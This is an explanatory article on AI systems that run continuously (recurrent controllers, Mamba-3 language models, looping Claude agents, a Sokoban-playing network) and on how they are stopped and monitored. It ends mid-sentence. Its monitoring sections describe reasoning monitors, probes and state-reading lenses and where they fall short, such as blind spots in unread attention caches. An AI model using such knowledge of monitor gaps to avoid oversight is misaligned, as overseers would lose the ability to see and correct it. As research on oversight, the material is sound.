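# AI systems that run continuously: recurrent models, reinforcement learning agents and controllers, and how to stop and monitor them

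## What it means for an AI system to run continuously

An AI system runs continuously when it keeps taking in information and acting on it without waiting for a person to ask. Robots work this way, and so do programs that fly drones or regulate industrial plants. A chatbot, the kind of AI most people know, computes a reply to each message and then stops, leaving nothing to interrupt. A continuous system has to be stopped while it is still acting, and if it is holding a machine upright, for example, stopping it may do more harm than letting it run. Monitoring is also different, because a continuous system never produces a finished piece of work to inspect.

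Both sorts of system usually rest on a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in most deployed systems they don't change after that, so anything the system retains about the last minute or hour must be stored somewhere else.

### One request and one control cycle

Nearly all chatbots use a transformer, a kind of network that reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its model Claude, gives an example in which a program sends the greeting "Hello, Claude", which counts as 12 tokens. The network processes them, picks a next token, adds it to the row, and repeats. The computation ends once it has produced the reply, "Hello!", which counts as 6 tokens and comes back with the label "end_turn".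 A developer can also cap the reply's length. In another example the cap is one token, so the network stops after producing the letter C.

By default the service is stateless, meaning that it carries no conversation over from one request to the next. If the person now asks a question, the program has to send the greeting, the reply and the question together, 30 tokens this time. A developer can also write the earlier replies by hand, and the network will process them like any others. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, where it expires five minutes after the last request, but the stored conversation is only a record, and no computation runs on it between requests.

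A controller is a program that repeatedly reads sensors and sets motors, valves or magnets. The textbook example is a cart that rolls left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Suppose the controller runs 50 times a second. In each 20-millisecond cycle it reads the angle of the pole, updates its hidden state (the numbers it carries from one step to the next as its memory), and sends a command to the motor. A clock triggers the next cycle whether or not anyone is watching, and there is no "end_turn". If the program freezes for a second, it misses 50 cycles, and by then the pole is probably falling.

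### Memory as an update rule

The cart example shows why a controller needs memory. Suppose its only sensor measures the pole's angle, and the pole is leaning three degrees to the right. If the pole is falling to the right, the cart should roll right to get underneath it. If the pole is already swinging quickly back towards upright, the same push will send it over on the other side. Researchers call this problem partial observability, because the observation leaves out something the right action depends on, in this case the pole's speed. The controller can't tell the two situations apart from a single reading, but it could from two in a row, so it has to keep some information from the past.

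A recurrent network does this with one rule, which it applies at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new input at step t, h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the previous step, and f is the function that the weights define. The hidden state is the network's memory, and f combines the old memory with the new input to produce the new memory. The same rule works for text. In the language models of RWKV, an open project, each token updates the hidden state, and the network predicts the next token from that state.

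The simplest case has a single number for its memory:

h_t = 0.9 h_{t-1} + x_t

If the state starts at zero and receives a 1 followed only by zeros, it goes 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, reaching 0.9^k after k steps. It halves when 0.9^k = 0.5, which gives k = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. After 22 steps, less than a tenth is left. At 50 steps a second, this memory loses half of what it holds about every 0.13 seconds. With 0.99 in place of 0.9, the half-life would be about 69 steps, and with exactly 1, the state would add up its inputs without decay.

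Real hidden states hold hundreds to millions of numbers, which can fade at different speeds. In the LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, learned "gates" control how much of the state is kept and how much is overwritten at each step. State-space models have a fixed-size hidden state and an update that is linear in that state, as in the example above, where the old state is only multiplied by something and added to. The best-known family of these models is Mamba, which includes Mamba-3. In Mamba the multiplier depends on the input, so the network can keep one word for a long time and drop another almost at once.

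### How a controller learns

Engineers often write the rule by hand for a task as simple as balancing a pole. For machines that are harder to control, they tend to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step, the agent (the learning program) gets an observation, such as the pole's angle, and chooses an action, such as a push to the left. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. For the cart, the reward could be 1 for every step on which the pole stays up.

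An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and here it is usually a network. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by one percent, the value when the pole stays up forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. If the agent will earn only ten more rewards before the pole drops, the value is about 9.6. Over many attempts, training adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to high-value situations become more likely.

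Engineers usually fix the weights after training and no longer use the reward. The deployed cart reads angles and sends pushes without being scored. In online learning, however, the weights keep changing for as long as the system runs, and the reward continues to shape the policy.

### Architecture and way of running

An AI system's architecture doesn't determine whether it runs continuously or computes only on request. Transformers and other networks are each used in both ways. People tend to assume that recurrent networks run continuously and transformers run on request, because recurrent networks suit continuous control and transformers became famous as chatbots.

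| | Runs on request | Runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | A chatbot such as Claude. Memory: the text of the conversation, which the program sends again with each request | A team of Claude agents that worked on a compiler for two weeks. Memory: files and version history on disk |
| **Not a transformer** | An RWKV-7 language model answering a question. Memory: a hidden state of fixed size | The cart's recurrent controller. Memory: a hidden state that changes 50 times a second |

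RWKV-7 shows that a chatbot can work without a transformer. A version that RWKV released in August 2026 has 7.2 billion weights and comes with a chat template, so a developer can call it in the usual way, with the computation ending after each answer. The project cautions that the template doesn't make the model a safety-aligned assistant. RWKV-7's update is linear in its hidden state, which makes it a state-space model in the broad sense used above. A state-space model uses only its current state to produce the next token. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a transformer uses stored numbers for every earlier token, so its memory use and time per token grow with the length of the text.

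In Zuo and colleagues' Falcon Mamba, that state consists of about 8.4 million numbers, leaving out some small buffers. The model has 64 layers, each with 8,192 channels that hold 16 numbers apiece, and the total is the same after ten words as after a whole novel. RWKV-7 has a different layout, with 32 layers of 64 blocks, each a 64-by-64 grid, but by coincidence its total is exactly the same.

The distinction between the architectures has also become less clear. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), combines both kinds of memory, so whether to call it a transformer is partly a matter of taste. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the model repeats a pattern of three layers that carry a fixed-size recurrent state, followed by one that uses full attention over everything that came before.

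The compiler agents are the odder case because each run of a transformer ends, yet the system ran for two weeks. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini did this in early 2026. He wrote a short script that started a new Claude session whenever the previous one finished, in an endless loop. Each session got the same instructions, which were to break the problem into small pieces, track the work and keep going until it was perfect. Sixteen agents ran this way in parallel. Every session began in a fresh container (a sealed-off software environment) with no context, so the memory had to be on disk, in progress files, README files and the history kept by git, a tool that records every change to code. The agents also used files to divide the work. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, and the others then had to pick something else.

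Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about a million read and 70,000 written per session. This gives some idea of how much reading this kind of memory requires, though surely not all of it was catching up on earlier sessions.

Other long runs follow the same plan. When Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days in August 2026, their common memory was a large graph of "cards". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, each card holds the statement of one theorem, plus its proof once the platform has accepted one. The final theorem uses 29,511 cards. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists the repository, files and documents as "externalized state". The lab-notes file that Anthropic recommends for long projects records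 the current status, the finished tasks, and the approaches that failed, with the reasons. These records are selective. When a task outgrows the text that a model can take in at once, the agent has to save a summary or write notes to a file, and Anthropic points out that the standard methods involve irreversible decisions about what to keep.

Some office agents fall between running continuously and running on request. They sit idle until an event, such as a new email or a change to a database entry, triggers them, then carry out a whole task with no person involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, counted six that run this way.

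### Kinds of stop

"Stopping" such systems can mean at least six things, which differ in what happens to the hidden state, the weights and the outside world.

*Pausing* a system suspends its loop and keeps every number in place, so that it can resume from the same point. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a soft pause of this sort for business software, which holds up one troublesome thread or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads what the company's agents write as they reason and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that staff then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Half an hour may be tolerable for an agent that edits code, depending on what it can do in the meantime, but the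 cart's controller goes through 90,000 cycles in that time.

After a pause, the system acts for a while on outdated memory. In the one-number example, h fades only when the system takes a step, so it keeps its value during a pause while the situation changes. Once the system resumes, the outdated part of h shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size within 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds. That is quick enough if the pole happens to be standing still, but a slower memory would take longer.

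*Cutting power* is cruder. It usually erases the hidden state, which is held in working memory, but the weights survive because there is a copy on disk. Killing a software process has much the same effect. One of Carlini's agents did this accidentally when it ran a command that killed every process of a certain type, including the one running its own loop. The files on disk survive such an accident, so a new loop could continue the work. A cart can't be restored this way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a machinery standard that distinguishes cutting power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. Escalators have both kinds of stop. Ordinary halts use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gently, because the emergency stop is immediate and can injure people standing on them.

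In an *override*, a person or a safety system temporarily chooses the actions instead of the policy. The *handback* is the moment the policy regains control. During an override, the policy's network may well keep running and updating its hidden state, but it has no effect on the motors. A *fallback controller* is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over when someone has stopped or distrusts the main one.

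*Bringing a system to a safe state* means steering it into a condition in which people can leave it alone without it causing harm. A chatbot is in a safe state whenever it isn't writing. The cart has to lower its pole first, and a walking robot that loses power while on its feet falls over. Perez notes that operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a fixed sequence, since an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was containing. The EU's AI Act, in the text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act never settles what counts as a safe state or who may order the halt. Defining a safe state looks like the harder problem, because for some machines the answer changes from second to second.

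Looping software agents have a version of this problem too. Perez observes that when an agent is halted, the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent remain, and somebody has to close each one separately. However, a language model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. Whoever controls that program can withdraw a password or cut a connection, and this works whatever the model writes.

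*Freezing learning* applies only to systems that learn online. The weights stop changing, but the system keeps acting with its current ones. This prevents bad behavior it has learned from getting worse but doesn't remove it, so freezing stops the system only in a narrow sense.

*Rolling back* means restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the weights, the hidden state or both. How hard this is depends on the kind of memory. A program can take a transformer chatbot back three messages by leaving them out of the next request. A fixed-size hidden state blends everything together, so there is no separate entry to delete. RWKV warns that its model can't support methods that need to rewind the state unless someone has kept earlier snapshots. Agents that work in files can go back to an earlier version of the files. None of these methods reverses effects in the outside world, such as a sent email or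 a dropped pole.

At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The survey relied on published information and did not test the products, so some agents may have undocumented stop controls.

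### Kinds of monitoring

An observer can watch a running system from outside by recording its inputs and actions. For the cart, these are angles and pushes, and for a software agent, they are messages, commands and changed files. Reading a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI's monitor does, is also observation from outside, because the reasoning is text the model has produced rather than the numbers inside it, although it is closer to the model's internal computation than a finished answer is.

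People outside an AI system can monitor it only as well as its record allows. Of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 10 showed a detailed trace of actions along with visible reasoning, 6 showed a summary of the reasoning, and 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when usage reached a limit. In an example from Anthropic's instructions for developers, Claude answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, but the developer is billed for 32 tokens. Most of the other tokens are reasoning, and the reasoning field is empty unless the developer has asked for a summary.

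The alternative is to read the internal numbers. These don't come with labels, and even a one-number memory is ambiguous, since a value of 1 could come from an input of 1 just now or from an input of about 1.9 six steps ago. A hidden state with more numbers provides more evidence, and the usual tool for reading it is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers. To build one for the cart, a researcher would record the hidden state over many runs, together with the pole's true speed, which the controller's sensor doesn't report. The researcher would then fit a simple formula that predicts the speed from the state, and test it on runs not used in the fitting. If the predictions are accurate on those runs, the hidden state contains the speed, but the policy may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the numbers and see whether the push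 changes too.

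## A language model with a fixed-size memory: Mamba-3

Mamba-3 is a design for language models that keep their whole memory of a text in a hidden state of fixed size, instead of storing numbers for every token as a transformer does. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the design as a faster alternative to the transformer. It is also a useful example for stopping and monitoring, because the small state is easy to save but doesn't let anyone look up what the model has read.

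### The update, step by step

State-space models come from signal processing and control engineering, where the state of a system changes smoothly over time. For a single input signal x(t), the equations are:

h′(t) = A(t) h(t) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t)ᵀ h(t)

The hidden state h(t) is a list of numbers, and h′(t) is the rate at which it changes. A determines how fast the state fades, B how the input enters it, and C how the output y is computed from it. In recent versions of Mamba, A is negative, so without any input the state decays towards zero.

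Text arrives as separate tokens, so the model needs a version of these equations that moves in steps. Mathematicians call this conversion discretisation. If a step lasts a time Δ and there is no input, the exact solution multiplies the state by e^(ΔA). The input adds an integral over the step. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 approximate the integral by taking the input at the end of the step and multiplying it by Δ:

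h_t = e^(Δ_t A_t) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

With A = −1 and Δ = 0.105, the multiplier is 0.9, as in the one-number memory described earlier. Mamba is "selective" because it computes Δ, B and C afresh from each token, so Δ works as a gate. If a token produces Δ = 2, the multiplier drops to 0.14 and the input gets a weight of 2, so the new token largely replaces the old content. With Δ = 0.01, the state keeps 99 percent of what it held and takes in almost nothing. Because Δ controls both forgetting and writing, a fact stays in memory only if Δ remains small for the tokens that follow it.

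A full model runs this update many times in parallel. The largest Mamba-3 models that Lahoti and colleagues trained have about 1.5 billion weights and 24 layers, each with 4,096 channels of 128 numbers each. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream, a list of numbers for the current token, and adds its output back to it. Apart from a few small buffers, only the hidden state carries information from one token to the next.

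### What Mamba-3 changes

Mamba-3 approximates the integral from both ends of the step, which brings the previous token's input into the update:

h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + β_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + γ_t B_t x_t

Here α_t = e^(Δ_t A_t), β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. The model computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Setting λ_t to 1 gives the older update. Setting it to ½ gives the trapezoidal rule from calculus, which is why the method is called "exponential-trapezoidal". The trapezoidal rule is more accurate for short steps because its error shrinks with Δ_t³ instead of Δ_t².

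Lahoti and colleagues tested the new update rule on models with 440 million weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 15.81 with the old rule, 15.76 with λ fixed at ½ and 15.72 when the model could set λ freely. A free λ gives up the guarantee of accuracy, so accuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason the new rule helps. The learned constants that Mamba-3 adds to B and C matter more, since perplexity rose to 16.49 without them. Together, the constants and the new rule made it possible to drop a small filter that earlier versions used to mix each token with its neighbours.

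Mamba-3 also makes the state complex-valued. In practice, it groups the state's numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token. The standard example of how this helps is parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A pair can act like an arrow that makes a half turn for every 1 and doesn't move for a 0. After 1, 0, 1, 1 it has made three half turns and points backwards, so the count is odd. Mamba-2 multiplies its old state by a positive number below 1, which shrinks the arrow but can't turn it. Rotating the entire state at each step would take extra time, so Mamba-3 keeps a running total of the rotations and applies it to B and C instead.

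The multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) form makes fuller use of the processor during generation. To generate a token, the processor has to fetch the state from memory, and the ordinary update does only about 2.5 operations for each byte moved. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295 per byte in matrix multiplications, so most of its capacity goes unused. The MIMO form writes several inputs into the same state at each step, four in the published models. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic without enlarging the state. Generation takes hardly any longer, but training takes about twice as long.

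### Results against other models

Lahoti and colleagues trained Mamba-3 models of four sizes, from 180 million to 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained a transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet (another network with a fixed-size state) at each size in the same way. The table gives results in percent for the largest size. The last row is for a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers.

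| Model, 1.5 billion weights | Average of seven language tests | Extracting facts, SWDE | Extracting facts, FDA | Finding a planted item in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 50.6 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| Mamba-3 with attention | 56.4 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 9.4 |

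Mamba-3 leads modestly on general language tests but falls far behind when it has to extract particular facts from a document. The transformer's zero in the last column is a bit misleading, because training used texts of at most 2,048 tokens and this transformer fails on longer ones. At 2,048 tokens, the transformer found the planted item every time, compared with 95.4 percent of the time for Mamba-3 and 53.8 percent for Mamba-2.

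To measure state tracking, the researchers trained much smaller models on strings of up to 160 symbols and tested them on strings of 256. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with brackets, Mamba-3 scored 87.8, below Gated DeltaNet's 93.5. Without the rotations, Mamba-3 failed all of these tasks, which is good evidence that the rotations enable it to track state.

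Mamba-3 has a speed advantage only when the output is long. With 512 tokens to read and 512 to generate, Mamba-3 and a transformer with about a billion weights took nearly the same time. With 16,384 of each, the transformer took about seven times as long as Mamba-3, even though it read the prompt faster. The MIMO version took about 8 percent longer than ordinary Mamba-3.

### The memory of a long text

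A transformer stores past tokens in its key-value cache. For each token, every layer saves a key, which is a list of numbers that later tokens use to find it, and a value, which is a list of numbers that they retrieve. The cache therefore grows with the text. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, and Mamba-2 2.7B are older models close enough in size to compare. Both have a width of 2,560, but Pythia has 32 layers and Mamba-2 has 64.

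Pythia's cache needs 2 × 32 × 2,560 numbers per token, or 163,840. Mamba-2 normally has twice as many channels as its width, so 5,120, with 128 numbers in each. Over 64 layers that makes about 41.9 million numbers, however long the text is. At two bytes per number, the totals are:

| Tokens read | Transformer's cache | Mamba-2's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 328 MB | 84 MB |
| 100,000 | 32.8 GB | 84 MB |

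The cache and the state are the same size at 256 tokens, which is less than a page of text. At 100,000 tokens the cache is about 390 times as large. Pythia can't handle a text that long, so the figure only illustrates the growth. The calculation assumes that each attention head keeps its own keys and values. Many newer transformers share them between heads. If eight heads shared each set, the cache would shrink to 4.1 GB, still almost 50 times the size of the state. The state of the 1.5-billion-weight Mamba-3 takes up 25 MB.

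### What a pause must save

A paused transformer can resume from its saved text alone, because the model can rebuild the cache by processing the text again. Saving the cache too avoids that delay. A Mamba model can also rebuild its state from the text, but it can resume immediately from a saved state, which is small enough to copy quickly.

A snapshot of Mamba-3 must include three things besides the state h. The first is the previous token's input, because the update uses it and the first step after the pause would otherwise lack a term. The second is the running total of the rotations, without which the model would write new tokens at the wrong angle relative to everything already in the state. The third is the last token generated, which is the next input. All three are small compared with the state.

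A saved state lets the model continue, but it isn't a transcript. If an operator keeps the state and throws away the text, nobody can reconstruct with certainty what the model read. In principle, an operator who wants to rewind the state can reverse the Mamba-2 update by subtracting the latest input and dividing by the multiplier:

h_{t-1} = (h_t − Δ_t B_t x_t) / e^(Δ_t A_t)

Calculating an earlier state from a later one requires the input text. Dividing by the decay factor also magnifies rounding errors, more than sevenfold in one step if the token had Δ = 2 and A = −1. Saving regular snapshots is more practical. For a text of 100,000 tokens, saving Mamba-2's state every 1,000 tokens would take 8.4 GB, and the model would have to reprocess at most 1,000 tokens from the nearest earlier snapshot to return to any point.

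### Why retrieval fails

Some facts can't be recovered from the state because they were barely written to it. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, October 2026) tested the usual explanation for Mamba's weak retrieval, which is that a fixed state fills up, using a task that needs very little memory. Two Mamba-2 models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion weights, were given a person's name, then a long phonebook, and then asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could ignore the other entries and store only ten digits. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew.

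The researchers then flagged the right entry by putting the word "target" in front of it. On long phonebooks, this more than doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight model. To find out why, they copied the gate values Δ for the ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged run. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the flagged run. Copying the unflagged run's values into the flagged run lowered its accuracy. Multiplying the gates for those ten digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 percent, or close to zero if the constant was small.

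So the gates can store the number, but they usually don't open far enough at the right moment. The model computes each layer's gates from the token's representation in that layer. With the flag, a probe could detect from this representation within one or two layers that the entry mattered. Without the flag, the signal took nearly ten layers to become clear, and several more to show up in the gates. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

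The size of the state still matters when a model doesn't have the question in advance. Yarden and colleagues cite a proof that the length of text from which a recurrent model can reliably retrieve information grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. Their own task was artificial, and they could not test Mamba-3 because only small research versions of it exist. Mamba-3's gates work on similar principles, so it may well have the same problem.

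The gates give an observer a compact record of how strongly the model wrote each token into memory. The 8-billion-weight model has 7,168 gates per token, compared with nearly 59 million numbers in its state. But the observer has to read the state to find out what the model wrote.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Lost in State Space* (May 2026), Wagh and Singh tried to read the state of Mamba-130M, an early model with 130 million weights. They kept the model frozen and trained small probes on its internal numbers. One probe received the raw state at the end of each sentence, with the 16 numbers in each channel averaged into one. On CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable, this probe labeled all 1,043 sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not, in each of three separate training runs.

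Four months later, Wang and Reid (2026) reported in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* that the state of Mamba-2 2.7B reveals more than its residual stream does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the state affect the model's final layer, averages this effect over 1,000 passages of text, and uses the result to translate a state into a ranking of words. It uses all the numbers in a layer's state without averaging them together. Unlike a trained probe, it doesn't need labelled answers.

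The researchers then gave the model prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, the intermediate concept in "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" is Seattle. A score near 1 means the lens ranks the concept at or near the top in at least one layer.

| Type of prompt | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
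| Several-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

When Wang and Reid shuffled the positions of the numbers in the state, the lens's scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.16, so its earlier scores were not just the result of using more numbers.

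The model's design is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Wang and Reid also tested a Mamba-1 model, of the same generation as Mamba-130M, and its state beat the residual stream on five of the six types of prompt. Size could still be part of the explanation, as their model was about 20 times larger than Mamba-130M.

Wagh and Singh suggest that the state vectors are too similar for a probe to tell apart. The vectors for two sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. For "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence about quantum entanglement, one value in the vector was −0.0032 and −0.0033 respectively. But their other results don't fit this explanation very well. A probe classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79 percent accuracy using the same kind of vector, which would be impossible if the input were effectively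 constant. They also read the model's outputs every 32 tokens. These outputs were even more alike than the raw states in a test on sentence pairs, yet a probe could use them on CoLA.

The way Wagh and Singh prepared the vectors looks like a better explanation. They averaged 16 numbers into one, which discards most of the state, and if a concept raises one number and lowers another, the changes can cancel out. They also rescaled each sentence's vector separately, which leaves in place the large part that all sentences share. If they had instead subtracted each value's average across all sentences and divided by that value's spread, the gap between −0.0032 and −0.0033 could have become large enough for a probe to use.

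Yarden and colleagues gave simple linear probes the complete state of a layer, more than a million numbers, after standardising each one. They used a version of the phonebook with professions instead of phone numbers. The probes could identify which of 20 professions belonged to the target, and they did so better when the entry carried the flag. This shows that ordinary probes can read a raw Mamba state, but it doesn't prove that averaging and scaling caused the failure on CoLA, because the models and the question were different. None of the three teams repeated the CoLA experiment on Mamba-130M with the full, standardised state, which would test this directly.

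A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state is empty. The lens is also limited as a monitor, because its score counts the best result from 63 layers for a concept the researchers already knew. Someone watching a live system wouldn't know which word or layer to look for.

An observer gets the fullest picture by reading the state and the residual stream together, because each can show words that the other doesn't. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the ranking in one layer's state from the word "Needle" to the end, but dropped out of the residual stream's top 100 for part of the question. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never made the state's top 100. After a list of 80 words, the lens found about seven of them among its top five words in Mamba-2's state, and about six in Mamba-3's.

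### Changing the state

To test whether a model uses the concepts that the lens can read, Wang and Reid tried to replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil. They moved the state and the residual stream from the first concept's direction towards the second's. With their best method, the new word appeared among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Editing the state alone worked in 258 trials, and reversing the direction of the edit worked in none.

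Getting a model to say a word is easier than getting it to reason with the word. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer becomes "Isaac", but edited models often answered "Newton". On Mamba-3, editing the state produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both the state and the residual stream produced it in none. On Mamba-2, the researchers removed up to ten readable directions at a time from the state in about half of the layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The lens can evidently show concepts that the model doesn't need for its answer or also stores elsewhere.

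Steering can also aim to improve a model's general performance. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) identified layer 20 of Mamba-130M as a bottleneck and multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. They report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. This figure may be unreliable because the paper's results are inconsistent. The text gives Mamba's largest gain as 17.5 percent, on a test of following instructions, but a table lists an accuracy of 72.5 percent on that test both with and without steering. The paper also gives Mamba's average gain as 23.3 percent, which is higher than its stated largest gain.

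Another way to inspect a model is with sparse autoencoders, networks that break its activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used them to compare Mamba-130M with a small transformer on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they looked for the transformer feature active on the most similar set of tokens, and counted 99.98 percent of the Mamba features as aligned.

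That number is less impressive than it sounds. A feature counted as aligned if its overlap with another feature was above 0.35, where overlap is the share of tokens activating either feature that activated both. Nagaraj and colleagues chose this threshold after seeing that all the overlaps lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and they had no random baseline for comparison. They also studied the residual stream rather than the recurrent state, so their result doesn't show whether tools built for transformers can read a recurrent state.

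### Hybrids with attention

Adding a few attention layers solves much of the retrieval problem. The hybrid in the table of results beat both the transformer and pure Mamba-3 at extracting facts, but did poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. Another version with an extra normalisation step raised the score in the last column from 9.4 to 96.0, but was somewhat worse at extracting facts from documents. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use layers like theirs mostly in hybrids.

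Most people who use models with fixed-state layers already use hybrids, which combine those layers with attention. Lahoti and colleagues say fixed-state layers have entered the mainstream, citing large hybrids from Nvidia, Tencent and the teams behind Kimi and Qwen. Kimi K3 is also a hybrid, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. Mamba-3 has not yet appeared in a model of that size.

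A hybrid has a fixed-size state and a growing attention cache, so a complete snapshot has to include both. If only one layer in six of a model like Pythia used attention, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink from 32.8 GB to about 5.5 GB, which is still far larger than the state. Monitoring also has to cover both the state and the cache. When Wang and Reid applied their lens to Nemotron, they read its recurrent state and residual stream but not its attention cache, so they could have missed anything stored only there.

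## A puzzle player whose plan can be read: the Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Researchers have trained recurrent networks to play it and found a map of the network's future pushes in its hidden state. An observer can therefore see some of the network's moves well before they happen, which is much harder with Mamba's state.

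The levels in these studies usually have a playable area of eight by eight squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull one. A box in a corner is stuck there, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose one target is in the entrance to a corridor, with a box right beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the player's way to the other box, so avoiding this mistake requires planning.

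### Three updates for each move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known Sokoban network, DRC (Deep Repeated, or Repeating, ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is laid out as a grid. In the usual DRC, every square of the board has its own numbers in each of three layers. Each update computes a square's new numbers mainly from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbors, using the same weights for every square. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board, so information from distant squares can reach it quickly.

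The DRC updates its hidden state three times before each move, instead of once:

s_{t,n} = f(s_{t,n-1}, i_t), for n = 1, 2, 3

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board, s_{t,0} is the state left over from the previous move, and s_{t,3} is the state the network uses to choose the next move. Researchers call these internal updates ticks. With three layers and three ticks, information passes through nine layers of computation per move.

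The network learns from reward alone. It gets 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step. Training makes a move more likely if the reward that followed it was higher than the network's estimate. Researchers call this method model-free because nobody gives the network the rules of Sokoban or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

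After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without memory solved 96 percent, and a system with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84 percent. Guez and colleagues inferred from this and other behavior that the DRC plans, but they didn't look for the plan inside it.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC that solved 97.3 percent of new levels. They then trained small probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. Each probe had 160 weights and took as input the 32 numbers that one layer's main memory holds for a square. The team trained the probes on 3,000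 games and tested them on another 1,000.

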